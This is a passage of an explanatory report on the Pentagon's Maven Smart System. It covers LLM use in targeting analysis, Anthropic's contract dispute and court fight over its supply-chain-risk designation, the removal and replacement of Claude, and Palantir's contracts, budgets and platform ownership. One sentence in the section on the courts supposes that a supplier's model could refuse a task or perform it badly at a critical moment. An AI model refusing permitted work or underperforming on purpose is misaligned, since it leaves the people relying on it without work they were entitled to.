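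LLMs can also work on the output of computer vision. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency before he left government in 2025, told Manson that LLMs can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An analyst might ask which launchers in a valley had moved that week, instead of scrolling through a week of detections. But the answer can only be as complete as the detections. If computer vision had found six launchers out of ten, roughly the rate Maven achieved for tanks in 2024, the answer would omit the other four without indicating that any were missing.

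An LLM's mistakes are harder to notice than a wrong label on an image. An analyst can see at a glance that a mislabeled object is a tractor. But a summary that omits the one important paragraph of a 40-page report may read just as well as a good one, and the analyst would have to open the report to discover the omission.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, describes Claude as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon, so the claims about its part in the Minab strike concern advice to people, not control of weapons.

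It is hard to say how much time the LLMs save. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. In ordinary working hours, that would reduce about 4,000 hours of work to four. It would also leave the planner about 14 seconds per strike, enough to approve a plan made by software but not to examine it. The claim does not separate the time saved by LLMs from the time saved by the shared data and the algorithm for ranking aircraft.

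### Why Claude came first

MSS connects to an LLM through a software layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). In a typical system of this kind, the software finds the records that are relevant to a user's question and that the user is cleared to see. It sends them to the model with the question and standing instructions, then displays the model's answer. The data, the permissions and the map all stay outside the model, so in principle a different model can answer the same request.

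Palantir offers far fewer models on classified networks than in its commercial catalogue, because every model needs security approval and has to run inside the protected system. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services to bring Claude to these networks. Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to run there.

The Pentagon planned to rely on more than one company, and in July 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But an award did not put a model on a classified network, and until early 2026 Claude was the only LLM publicly known to be working on one.

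Emil Michael, the under secretary whose research and engineering office oversees the CDAO, said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that he could not easily turn on other models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael called this reliance a mistake even apart from the dispute over contract terms, because any single supplier might fall behind its competitors. He is right, and that risk existed before the dispute began.

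### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the sequence of events from the court opinion in Anthropic's later lawsuit. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon had accepted these limits, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

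The next day, hours before the first strikes on Iran, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email on 4 March.

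The Pentagon held that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei said the company was committed to defending the United States but would not give up its "red lines". Anthropic objected to possible mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention, but not to military use in general. US forces used Claude through MSS in the Iran war and, through another Palantir system, in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela.

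A promise to obey the law would not have settled Anthropic's concerns, because Pentagon policy may allow automated weapons that a person merely supervises, and the government is the first to decide whether its own surveillance is lawful. But the Pentagon reasonably worries that a contract can't anticipate every situation, and that a commander can hardly ask a supplier during an operation whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance.

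There seems to be no public example of Anthropic's two prohibitions blocking a task in MSS. The dispute was therefore probably about future uses, and whether a supplier should have any say in them.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon somewhat supports this reading. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after public and internal backlash. If those limits resemble Anthropic's, the Pentagon cannot have objected only to the content of Anthropic's limits, although small differences in wording could matter a great deal.

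### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and found the Pentagon's actions troubling and retaliatory.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Henderson dissented.

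Relying on another company's model carries some risk. Anthropic trains Claude and decides how each version behaves, so a version could refuse a task or perform it badly at a critical moment. But OpenAI, Google and xAI have the same power over their own models. If the designation depends on Anthropic's willingness to say no, it is based more on the company's opinions than on its technology, which is close to what the judge in San Francisco found.

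The D.C. Circuit's decision matters more in practice because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over designations under the 2018 law. Michael had predicted this two weeks earlier. He accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California and called the D.C. Circuit more oriented towards national security.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the broader concern that the Pentagon could punish any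 US company for refusing its demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

A week later, 17 former officials supported the petition, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They called the security rationale a pretext, partly because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it had taken any formal steps. Hegseth's post did come four days before his determination, which suggests that the Pentagon made the decision first and documented it afterwards, though it does not show that the risk was imaginary.

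A better reason to doubt that the danger was urgent is that the Pentagon went to war the day after Hegseth's announcement with Claude still in MSS, and gave itself about six months to remove Claude. The Pentagon could reply that suddenly removing a tool in wartime may be more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court overturned decisions favouring the executive branch. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude again.

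### Getting Claude out

Hegseth's post implied that Claude would be gone by late August. Breaking Defense obtained several memos that show how the date changed and reported on them in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*.

| Who set the deadline | When | Removal due by |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, on social media | 27 February | 27 August |
| The Pentagon's chief information officer, first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
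| The chief information officer, second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, for its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

The chief information officer's two memos are almost identical, but the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not respond to Breaking Defense's questions. After the second memo, the Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own version of the order, which was less than a page long.

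Contractors had the harder job of finding out where they used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that an application it licenses sends text to an Anthropic model. This could affect MSS too, since at least 21 companies have helped to build it. CSIS also raises the possibility that programmers used Claude to write or test the platform's code, though neither the government nor its contractors have said so. Any code Claude wrote would remain after the model was removed.

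MSS users stopped using Claude at different times. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton quote Colonel Arlon Smith of Project Dynamis as saying on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in MSS. The Marine Corps was still introducing the system and probably had few tools that depended on Claude, while Central Command was using MSS to fight a war.

In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon also reached agreements to bring other companies' models to classified networks. CSIS lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its Grok models. The agreements did not immediately make the models available in MSS. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 8 June 2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

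Michael said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September and would finish by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or the amount of work. He said the work on MSS and other Palantir software had moved "months ago". If the June tests included MSS, Claude was probably removed from the platform in June or July, after the main air campaign against Iran had ended.

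The removal appears to have finished roughly on time. On 11 October, twelve days after the last deadline, Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon had "already" replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact. His account agrees with Michael's on MSS, and both men were in a position to know. Sankar's word is weaker evidence about classified systems that Palantir does not run.

No single model took Claude's place. Michael mentioned people on Maven using ChatGPT and Grok. Sankar gave a longer list for the department as a whole: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said users who build AI applications choose which model to use, so Google's models and Nemotron may also be available in MSS, but the evidence for ChatGPT and Grok is more direct.

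The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the Pentagon can keep its own copy and run it for as long as it likes. Nvidia could not withdraw or change that copy. This removes much of the risk of depending on a supplier, though the model may be less capable than the best closed ones.

### How interchangeable the models are

Palantir's claim holds up well for the software itself. A source close to the company told Scientific American in March that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine reported that a swap takes minutes. MSS kept running with new models, so AIP evidently did not depend on anything unique to Claude.

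Fully replacing Claude took far longer. Anthropic received its notice in early March, and the department was still testing alternatives three months later. Security reviews probably took up much of this time, because any replacement needs approval before it can be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

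GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's separate portal for commercial AI, had similar delays with less sensitive information. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available for unclassified work in early July. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing. That was about eight weeks late. MSS is on different networks, so its approvals may have gone faster or slower.

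Even after a new model is approved as safe to have on the network, tools built on the old model may not work as well with it. Suppose staff have an assistant that picks out diplomatic cables that could affect military flights, like the app that Transcom built, and they have adjusted its instructions until it rarely misses one. A new model may respond to the same instructions slightly differently. If the old model missed 2 percent of the important cables and the new one misses 5 percent, a test on 100 important cables would find about two misses with the old model and five with the new one, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The staff would need many more cables, already sorted by people, to be confident that the assistant had become worse.

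Users who spent months with Claude learned which of its answers needed a second look. They must also relearn this for the new model, which has its own weaknesses. Kahn worries about a somewhat higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in a switch. People may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expects the most experienced users to be the most exposed because they had built the most elaborate workarounds.

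That warning came in March, before the replacement, and reports since then have been mostly favourable. Michael said that people on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster" than both. But he had negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic and gave no figures. Speed is useful, but it doesn't show how often the answers are right. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude if the classified network had an old version.

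One official told Vincent that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, however, and blamed its restrictions, such as the inability to build agents or connect it to an inbox. Putting Claude on GenAI.mil under the same restrictions might not have helped much, because people still could not have used it fully.

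Sankar's claim that the change had no operational impact is therefore hard to assess. It could mean that MSS never stopped working, which is plausible, or that the quality of its answers stayed the same, which nobody has publicly measured. The Pentagon could check answer quality by comparing how the old and new models answer the same past questions with known answers, if it tested Claude before deleting it or kept a record of Claude's replies.

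Having several models makes the next replacement easier, since a second one will already have approval, but it also means more testing. Transcom's tech experts built about 33 apps in two weeks. If every app could run on models from four companies, there would be about 132 combinations to test, and each new version of a model would require more tests. Most teams will probably test only the model they choose until they need another, so a future switch could still take longer than the minutes needed to install the software.

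## The contract, the budget and who owns the system

The Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months because the rest of MSS stayed in place. Replacing Palantir would be a much larger job, and in 2026 the Pentagon instead planned to make MSS a permanent programme and spend far more on it.

### Ceilings, orders and requests

Public figures for the cost of MSS range from $100 million to $2.3 billion, mostly because they measure different things. A contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract. An order commits it to buy something under that ceiling. A budget request is only what it asks Congress for.

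In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir the first large contract, worth up to $480 million over five years, to bring MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. That September the Army Research Laboratory signed a separate five-year contract to widen access, worth $100 million according to GovCon Wire. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the first contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing future demand.

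The requests for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, are larger still. DefenseScoop (2026) found more than $2 billion in the Pentagon's budget documents for command-and-control licences and engineering support. More than $1.5 billion of that is to expand access to MSS, and $60 million is for a little-known Virtual Joint Operations Center. CSIS and the law firm Greenberg Traurig both give a figure of $2.3 billion, but this covers MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform. The $1.5 billion is for expanding access to MSS and may leave out other spending on it, so the difference of roughly $0.8 billion isn't necessarily the cost of the Joint Fires Network.

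| Date | Amount | Type of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Contract ceiling | MSS at five commands and the Joint Staff, over five years |
| May 2024 | $153 million | First order under that ceiling | MSS licences |
| September 2024 | $100 million | Separate Army contract | Wider access to MSS, over five years |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | New ceiling for the 2024 contract | MSS through 2029 |
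| Spring 2026 | More than $1.5 billion | Budget request for fiscal 2027 | Expanding access to MSS |
| Spring 2026 | $2.3 billion | Budget request for fiscal 2027 | MSS and the Joint Fires Network |

ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* appears to make two mistakes about these figures. It spreads the $2.3 billion over five years, whereas CSIS and Greenberg Traurig present it as the request for fiscal 2027. It also treats the earlier ceiling as money that Maven had already received, but a ceiling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to spend anything.

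The MSS request for that one year is larger than the 2024 contract's entire ceiling through 2029. $1.5 billion comes to $15,000 for each of the 100,000 users that the Pentagon reported in September. If the money doubled the number of users, it would come to $7,500 each. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an actual price per user.

None of these accounts gives an amount that Congress has approved. Puresource News identifies the budget line for the $2 billion as "Mission Command Applications", so that is the line to check in the fiscal 2027 appropriations. Even the approved amount would not show how much Palantir receives, because the line also pays for other products. The computing power that MSS needs is part of a separate request for $46 billion over several years for government-owned data centres. According to Harper, that proposal was still before Congress on 22 September.

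Palantir may also receive money outside these figures. In a memo on 4 August 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for further funding through 2028 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). He did not name the products, but he wrote that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. The work therefore seems separate from MSS, although a 90-day munitions forecast would need the same kind of data.

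Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, notes that the memo does not mention the justifications an agency must give for buying without competition. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department routinely issues such planning memos for many suppliers, but declined to name another one. The justifications may come with the orders, since the memo is an instruction to find money and not yet a contract.

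### Feinberg's memo and the September deadline

The main purpose of Feinberg's earlier memo, dated 9 March 2026, was to make MSS a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg as saying that this would provide the "stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop the system. The four-page memo also gave officials almost two dozen instructions to complete by the end of September.

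A programme with its own budget line does not have to compete each year for money left over from other work. It also gains defenders in the Pentagon and Congress, which makes it harder to cancel. But it should also face more formal scrutiny. DefenseScoop reports that Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability.

Part of Maven was already a program of record. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* states that Project Maven gained that status when it moved to the NGA in 2023, and that it supplied cloud infrastructure, software and AI for the CDAO's work. The 2026 memo was about the Palantir platform that people use directly.

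Besides moving oversight of MSS to the CDAO within 30 days, Feinberg moved the role of authorizing official from the NGA to the research and engineering office. An authorizing official formally accepts the security risk of running a system on a military network. The CDAO is part of the same office, so that office is now responsible both for delivering MSS quickly and for deciding whether it is secure enough. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that such a rushed transition had probably left "a lot of flaws" in security. The official gave no example, but a more independent approver would be a sensible precaution.

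Feinberg also ordered officials to move all MSS contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army signed that agreement in 2025, and it allows up to $10 billion in orders over ten years. Unlike the 2024 contract, it is large enough for a request of $1.5 billion in one year.

The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether it met the September deadline. Some of the work was clearly done, because by early August the CDAO had its own programme director for MSS, which suggests day-to-day oversight had moved there. But a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that month that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the new status as something Feinberg had ordered. Vincent described it the same way on 24 November, without reporting that the transition was complete.

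Missing the date would not necessarily have violated the order, because Feinberg had allowed the research and engineering office to change the timetable if a task would harm the delivery of MSS to its users. The Pentagon may also have finished the paperwork without announcing it. But officials talk readily about the system's growth and would have had good reason to mention this milestone, so some of the transition was probably unfinished in late November.

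The system's permanent home is also unsettled. Feinberg told Emil Michael, who runs the research and engineering office, to consider placing MSS under a potential CJADC2 programme office. Pentagon leaders separately floated an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office. It would build a new platform combining MSS with Edge Data Mesh, a CDAO project for sharing data among forward units. It is unclear whether the two proposals are for the same office. The second could make the Pentagon less dependent on Palantir if other companies supplied major parts of the new platform, or more dependent if everything else had to connect through MSS.

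The memo promised clear accountability, but eight months later the Pentagon would not tell Vincent who was running the MSS programme. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, said that reorganizing was normal but that the name of the person in charge of Maven "isn't a minor detail".

### What auditors found about CJADC2

Feinberg based his case for the new status on CJADC2, the effort to link sensors, weapons and commanders across the services. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2. Albon reported that the Pentagon would not say what the capability included, and that Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, would not confirm whether MSS was part of it.

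Besides the missing framework and goals, the Government Accountability Office's April 2025 audit found, according to CSIS, that military departments were duplicating one another's efforts, restrictive rules limited data sharing, and staff knew little about the lessons from experiments.

MSS could reduce the duplication, because fewer services would have reason to build their own map if they all used one platform. It can do much less about the rules, because classification would still keep some data from users. A shared platform might spread lessons from experiments, but only if someone records them and developers act on them.

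The missing goals are the most serious problem in judging the 2027 request. Licences are easy to count, but to know whether $1.5 billion is good value, Congress would need to compare it with a result, such as how long it takes to pass a target from one service's sensor to another's weapon, or what share of those targets prove correct. The Pentagon could measure both before and after a command receives the latest version of MSS.

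Two later audits cover related systems rather than CJADC2 as a whole. The Inspector General's 2026 audit of Advana found weak checks on incoming data, and in August the Government Accountability Office called for better cost and schedule information on the Army's new command systems. Neither audit shows whether the Pentagon has fixed the problems from April 2025, but both suggest that similar problems persist elsewhere.

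### Who owns what

The Marine Corps and outside critics disagree about who owns MSS. In its October 2026 licensing message, quoted by Vincent, the Corps calls MSS a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform that contains data and interfaces owned by the Defense Department. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, even though taxpayers helped pay for its development.

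The Corps' phrase is commonly used for arms factories that the government owns and a company runs. Owning software normally means having the right to copy and change its source code and to give it to another supplier. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has that right for MSS as a whole. Cameron Stanley, whose office oversees the system, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in March. The contracts are for licences, which an owner would not need. According to Palantir's documentation, MSS runs on the Palantir Platform, the company's general product.

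Toh and Mullins are therefore very probably right about the core software. The Marine Corps may have meant that the government owns the installation Marines use, including its accounts and cloud environment, or that it controls the programme. Parts that Palantir built specifically for Maven could be an exception. US defence procurement rules usually give the government broad rights in custom software it paid for, but only the standard licence for a commercial product. Which rule applies depends on contract clauses the Pentagon does not appear to have published.

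The Corps' message is more useful on the data and interfaces. The table gives the most likely position for each part of the system, based on these statements and how such contracts usually work.

| Part of MSS | Likely owner | What the Pentagon could take with it |
|---|---|---|
| Core software, such as the map and targeting tools | Palantir | Nothing, unless its contract grants extra rights |
| Military data, including target records | The Pentagon | All of it, if Palantir's software can export it in a usable form |
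| Interfaces that connect MSS to other systems | The Pentagon, according to the Marine Corps | The connections, though a new supplier would have to adapt its software to them |
| Apps, dashboards and workflows that users built | Unclear | The designs and rules, but probably not working apps |
| AI models | The Pentagon or the companies that supply them | Models that it owns or licenses separately |

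With ODIN, the Marine Corps' reporting app, for example, the Corps could keep every truck count and the list of fields that units fill in. But it would probably have to rebuild the app, reconnect the databases that feed it, and check that each commander still saw the right units.

That is manageable for one app, and perhaps for many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have built 1,000 apps worth keeping and that each takes two people a week to rebuild and test. Rebuilding and testing them all would take about 40 person-years. A six-hour course for 100,000 users would take 600,000 hours, or roughly 300 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, the rebuilding and training together would cost $68 million, less than 5 percent of the 2027 request for MSS.

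Rebuilding apps and retraining people would therefore probably be smaller obstacles to replacing Palantir than finding another company with an equally good platform, security approval on each classified network, and a way to take over during operations. During the switch, commands would probably have to run both systems for months, and a target that someone removed from one system's list might remain on the other's.

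The history of past decisions would also be hard to move. MSS should hold records of who approved a target, what they saw and when. Investigators would need those records after a strike like the one in Minab, but a simple export of current data might leave them out or separate them from the map needed to interpret them.

The War Data Platform could make it easier to switch suppliers. If it holds the authoritative data and MSS mainly displays it, a new supplier could connect to the same source. But if commands store corrections, links between records and target histories only in MSS, the Pentagon would still own the data but have much more trouble using it elsewhere. To judge this risk, the Pentagon could export one command's data and rebuild ten of its workflows in another company's software, which would be more informative than the phrase "government-owned".

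### Renting or building

How quickly MSS spread is good evidence for renting. The contract covered five combatant commands in May 2024, and less than two years later all eleven were using the system. Emelia Probasco, who studied how the military developed it, told DefenseScoop that it was growing "because people like it". By contrast, the Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing MARS, its replacement for the old target database, and has not finished.

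The comparison is somewhat unfair to the DIA. MARS has to become the official record and take over decades of entries, while MSS can display a record without correcting it. MSS was also slow to mature. Work on a platform for Maven began in 2018, and the production contract came six years later. During that time the government paid for prototypes, soldiers tested them, and at least 21 companies contributed. The Pentagon therefore carried some of the development risk of a system it now rents.

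Renting also brings updates that the Pentagon does not have to design. Palantir added checks for inconsistent intelligence after the Minab strike, and its software accepted new language models after the Pentagon banned Claude. A supplier with many customers can spread the cost of such work. But Palantir decides what to improve in its core product unless the contract gives the Pentagon a say. A government team might have added the intelligence checks sooner, though the history of MARS gives little reason to assume so.

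In principle, a customer who rents a product can also stop paying if it disappoints. MSS's popularity supports the case for buying it, but leaving becomes harder as commands put more of their work into the system.

Price is the most obvious objection. Vincent notes that much about Palantir's pricing is reportedly classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon gets a good deal. The contract ceiling rose 2.7-fold in a year while the number of users roughly quadrupled, so the higher ceiling alone does not show that Palantir charged more. The greater risk comes at renewal, when Palantir will know how hard it would be for the Pentagon to switch. Combining purchases in one agreement should give the Pentagon more bargaining power, but less if it has no alternative to Palantir.

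Palantir responds to the charge of lock-in by saying that MSS is open to other companies' products. Clark said in 2024 that the company wanted to integrate any new sensor or AI tool the government bought. In March 2026 Palantir described examples in which MSS took in detections from another AI system and from drone sensors. This openness is useful, and the replacement of Claude showed that some parts are interchangeable. But it does not make Palantir's own platform interchangeable, and each product that connects to MSS gives users another reason to stay with it.

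Toh and Mullins are most concerned about oversight. They argue that a military that rents its technology has limited control over the models, algorithms and data pipelines behind life-and-death decisions. This is plausible, since government engineers can't freely examine or change a company's proprietary code. But government ownership has not guaranteed good oversight either. The target database that listed the Minab school as part of a naval base belongs to the government, and a Pentagon office ran Advana without the checks the Inspector General wanted.

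Ownership probably matters less than access and expertise. A contract can require Palantir to hand over logs, test results and details of how its algorithms rank targets. The Pentagon also needs people who can understand this material and have the authority to stop using a feature. It could have the material and the people while renting the software, and owning the software would not guarantee either.

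Using one platform everywhere also means that a serious fault, a successful cyberattack or a dispute with Palantir could affect all eleven combatant commands at once. Maven has already lost suppliers for reasons that had little to do with how well their products worked. Google left after its employees protested, Apple bought the firm that took over Google's algorithms, and the Pentagon banned Claude. Palantir has shown no sign of leaving and has close ties to the current administration, but the Pentagon wants a system that will outlast both the administration and the company's present leaders.

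Using many separate systems has weaknesses too, because each needs security updates and trained staff, and people make mistakes when they copy data between them. One well-defended platform may be safer on an ordinary day, even if a failure would do more damage. The Pentagon could limit that damage by keeping a basic second system that commands practise using. Older tools such as the Army's CPCE could fill that role for a while, but only if units stay trained on them and maintain the equipment.

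Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key parts of its technology, especially the data systems, though they acknowledge that this would bring upfront costs and inefficiencies. They would still have the military buy commercial technology, which they accept can save money and make use of private innovation. This is close to the division of work that Stanley describes, in which the government controls the War Data Platform and rents MSS as the interface. In practice, though, companies including Palantir also do much of the work on the War Data Platform.

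### Palantir's protest over MARS

Competition could address several of these objections, because a company that might lose its contract has reason to keep prices down and respond to complaints. In its dispute with the DIA, Palantir was an outsider and demanded a chance to compete.

The company relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to define their needs so that commercial products can meet them wherever practicable. It had used the law before, when the Army sought one contractor to develop the next version of its main intelligence-processing system. According to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the trial court agreed that the Army had failed to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs, and the appeals court upheld an injunction against the Army.

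Palantir made much the same argument about MARS. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the company accused the DIA of wasting taxpayers' money and breaking the law by building a system from scratch instead of considering a commercial one. The DIA replied that MARS consisted mostly of commercial software in a modular, open design.

If the DIA's description is accurate, both sides wanted commercial software but disagreed about who should assemble it. The DIA could buy parts from several companies, connect them and later replace the ones that performed badly. Palantir could supply a more complete product, probably sooner, but the agency would depend on Palantir for most of it. The eight years of development count strongly against the DIA's record, though they don't prove that Palantir's product could do the job.

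Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* reports the outcome but calls the disputed system ASTRA, an AI-enabled platform for intelligence analysis, while Axios refers only to MARS. Both describe the same agency and argument, so ASTRA was probably the next contract in the MARS effort, although neither outlet connects the two.

Palantir first protested around 18 May 2026 to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over government purchases. The DIA tried to correct the problem, and GAO dismissed the case on 3 June. Palantir protested again on 20 July. Four days later the DIA withdrew its request for bids, saying it wanted to review its acquisition strategy. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (Unknown)* (2026) records a second dismissal on 27 August, which presumably closed the renewed protest.

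Palantir's protest was dismissed, but it still stopped the DIA's purchase. As OrangeSlices' *Protest Dismissed* points out, a dismissal can mean that the agency has already acted on the complaint. Palantir did not get a ruling on whether the DIA had broken the law. The agency had also withdrawn a related project, Prometheus, after a similar protest in 2025.

The result is weak evidence that competition works. A company persuaded an agency to reconsider, and any rival with a commercial product could try the same argument. But nobody won a contract, and the protest produced no public comparison of Palantir's software with the DIA's. The withdrawal also ended only one MARS purchase, and any further delay keeps the 1980s database in use longer.

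The law also helps a company enter a market more than it helps a rival replace MSS. Palantir could protest because the DIA had asked for bids. Once MSS moves to the Army's enterprise agreement, the Pentagon can order more of it without opening a new competition, which leaves rivals with far fewer decisions to challenge. The Pentagon also increasingly uses special agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. Their value rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The Government Accountability Office found that the department does not systematically track how many of the prototypes these agreements pay for lead to production contracts.

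If Palantir supplied MARS, one company would run both the official record of targets and the screen on which commanders choose among them. The two systems might then share corrections more easily, and a note like the one about the Minab school could reach the people who needed it. But a fault in shared software could put the same mistake in both systems, and the Pentagon would find it harder to replace either one. If the DIA seeks bids again, it could reduce that risk by requiring the winner to let other companies' software read and correct the target records.
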